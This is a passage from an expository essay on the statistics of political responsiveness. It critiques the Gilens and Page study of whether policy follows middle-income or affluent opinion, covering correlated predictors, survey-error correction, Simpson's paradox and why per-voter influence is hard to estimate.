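The two groups' opinions have a correlation of 0.95. Spending equals high-income opinion every year, so the regression gives the high-income group a slope of 1 and the middle-income group a slope of 0.

But the table would look the same if the council followed only the middle-income group and building costs raised spending by half a million in years 1 and 4 and lowered it by half a million in years 2 and 5. The true slopes would then be 0 for the high-income group and 1 for the middle-income group.

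The regression gets the *sum* of the slopes right in both cases. To see why, write *M* and *H* for the groups' opinions and *s*ₘ and *s*ₕ for their slopes. Then

*s*ₘ*M* + *s*ₕ*H* = (*s*ₘ + *s*ₕ)(*M* + *H*)/2 + (*s*ₕ − *s*ₘ)(*H* − *M*)/2.

The two groups' opinions mostly move together, so the sum of the slopes can be estimated more precisely than the difference, which has to be estimated from small changes in the gap between the groups. If both groups' opinions vary equally and have a correlation *r*, the standard error of the difference is √((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) times that of the sum. For *r* = 0.94 that is 5.7 times, so estimating the difference as precisely as the sum would take about 32 times as much data.

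### Income groups and American policy

The correlation of 0.94 comes from the best-known study of this kind, which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published in 2014. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded whether the change took place within four years, and measured how far the main interest groups favoured or opposed it.

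In separate regressions, middle-income opinion, high-income opinion and interest groups' positions each predicted policy, with slopes of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59. In a joint regression, the slope for middle-income opinion fell to 0.03, while those for high-income opinion and interest groups fell only to 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

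These slopes relate the chance that a proposal becomes law to the support for it, so they are not strictly opinion-sensitivities. They are closer to the yes/no indices, which measure a voter's effect on the chance that a proposal passes.

The result also depends on a correction for survey errors that affect both groups' answers to the same question. Gilens and Page made this correction because putting the raw figures for both groups into one regression gave implausible estimates, which they attributed to these errors. They estimated that the errors account for 17% of the covariance between the two groups' measured support. Removing them lowers the correlation between the two groups' support from 0.94 to 0.78.

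We can check how much this matters by leaving out the interest groups and assuming that both groups' support varies equally. The joint slopes then follow from the separate slopes and the correlation *r*:

middle-income slope = (0.64 − 0.81*r*)/(1 − *r*²)

high-income slope = (0.81 − 0.64*r*)/(1 − *r*²)

| Assumed correlation | Middle-income slope | High-income slope | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
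| 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.94 | −1.04 | 1.79 | 0.75 |

At 0.78, these formulas nearly reproduce the published slopes. The sum hardly changes from row to row, but the middle-income group's share ranges from a sixth to below zero. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, also finds that the results are sensitive to the correction, and argues that the estimate of shared error is almost certainly too high. A smaller correction would make the middle-income slope negative. Policy is unlikely to move against the middle class whenever its opinion changes, so a negative slope would suggest that the regression leaves out something important.

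### Replies to Gilens and Page

Bashir (2015) used a simulation to argue that highly correlated opinions often make a sizeable influence look like zero. This part of the critique is weak because the simulation kept only about 5% of the random datasets it generated and turned a continuous outcome into a yes or no. Without these two steps, near-zero estimates appear in under 1% of the datasets instead of about 20%. High correlation makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them, whereas a wrong correction for survey error does bias them.

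Bashir's simpler finding holds up better. Middle-income people got the result they wanted in 47% of the 185 cases where they and the rich were on opposite sides. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win*, found that the two groups agree on more than 90% of policies and that the rich win 53% of the disagreements. These findings contradict the popular summary of the study, that the rich almost always win.

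However, these are rates of success. If a coin decided every policy, each group would win about half of the disagreements and neither would have any influence. Middle-income people also preferred the status quo more often when the groups disagreed, which helped them because most proposed changes fail.

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where the groups' support differs, policy ends up about where it would be if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this is not enough, and pointed out that the affluent are twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favour. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison covers only 5.1% of cases, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

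Both can be right. If policy suits the middle class only because the affluent want the same things, the middle class has no influence, like the little brother who usually gets his way but has no vote. Giving the middle class influence would then change few outcomes.

### Keeping only the disagreements

In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate the groups by keeping only proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This left 723 proposals for the 10th and 90th income percentiles. The slope was 0.02 for low-income opinion and 0.46 for high-income opinion. Many later studies used the same method.

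Enns's 2026 paper shows that this method can indicate unequal influence where none exists. When he simulated policies on which both groups had equal influence, the method gave slopes of −0.01 and 0.49, almost the same as for the real policies. The cause is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

Four imaginary types of proposal illustrate this:

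| Type | Low-income support | High-income support | Share that becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 30% |

High-income people support types 1 and 2 more than low-income people do, and low-income people support types 3 and 4 more. Within each pair, success is 10 points higher when low-income support is 20 points higher. But across all four types, the slope for low-income support is exactly 0.

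One explanation is that both groups have equal influence. Each point of support from either group would then add a quarter of a point to a proposal's chance of becoming law, and proposals the affluent like more would get an extra 10 points for some other reason. Another explanation is that only the affluent have influence, and a proposal's chance of becoming law is 10 points plus half of their support. Both explanations fit all four rows perfectly.

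Enns removed the paradox by allowing for a head start, and the slopes in the real data became 0.33 for the 10th percentile and 0.31 for the 90th. He concludes that these data cannot show whose preferences policy follows, because when he simulated policies that followed only the affluent, a corrected method still gave low-income opinion a slope of 0.31.

In the real data, proposals that the affluent like more than poorer people do also pass more often than the affluent's own support would predict. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of people at the 90th income percentile supported a cut in Medicare, compared with 6% at the 10th, but the affluent still overwhelmingly opposed it. He suggests that organised interests, politicians' own views or the super-rich may be responsible for the higher pass rate. People at the 90th percentile are not super-rich,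 since their family income was about $155,000 in 2022, roughly that of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California.

WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness* compares 25 studies. Most find that responsiveness rises with income, but some find no difference and a few find that it is higher for poorer people. If many of the studies share the problems Enns describes, the majority finding is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests.

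### From slopes to causes

Bashir points out that Gilens and Page's causal claim rests only on including several variables in one regression. This does not establish causation if an omitted variable affects both opinion and policy. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes took place 23% of the time even when neither income group favoured them, and the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

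Gelman (2026), in an exchange with Enns, describes how a slope can arise even if officials don't respond to opinion. The political differences between Republican and Democratic states follow the opinions of richer voters much more closely than those of poorer voters. Officials' positions would therefore track richer voters' opinions even if no official gave those voters special attention. Policies and campaigns can also change opinion. This is a problem for Matsusaka's data because the referendums took place some months after the legislators' votes.

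The evidence is better for the public as a whole, because its opinions differ enough from the interest groups' positions to tell the two apart. With both measured on scales from 0 to 1, Enns finds a slope of 2.95 for public opinion and 2.66 for interest groups. These are still associations, but they make it hard to maintain that policy is unrelated to what the public wants. To get closer to a causal estimate, researchers need changes in opinion or in the electorate that are unrelated to policy, such as new district boundaries that give a legislator different voters.

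### From a group to one voter

Even a perfect experiment on groups would not measure the outcome's sensitivity to one voter's opinion, which averages one in a million in an electorate of a million. If that opinion varied as much from election to election as the outcome does for other reasons, we would need about 4 trillion elections to distinguish its effect from zero with 95% confidence.

Dividing a group's slope by its number of members gives each member's sensitivity only if they all have the same sensitivity, as they do when the outcome is the average opinion. Under the median, one voter has all the sensitivity and the rest have none. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model with abstention, some members can have a negative sensitivity while their group's total is positive. The group's slope could be the same in all three cases.

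The chance of casting the deciding vote is easier to estimate than opinion-sensitivity because the law specifies how to count votes, and only the other votes are uncertain. For opinion-sensitivity, the rule that turns opinions into policy is uncertain too. A researcher who assumes a rule can calculate every voter's sensitivity from a survey of opinions, but the answer depends on the rule assumed.

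Dividing people by opinion instead of income would help test the rule. If policy follows the average opinion, groups of equal size have equal slopes. If it follows the median of noisy opinions, the groups nearest the outcome have the largest slopes. If distant voters stay home, the groups farthest away may have negative slopes. But the opinions of these groups also tend to rise and fall together, which would make their separate slopes as hard to estimate as those of the income groups.
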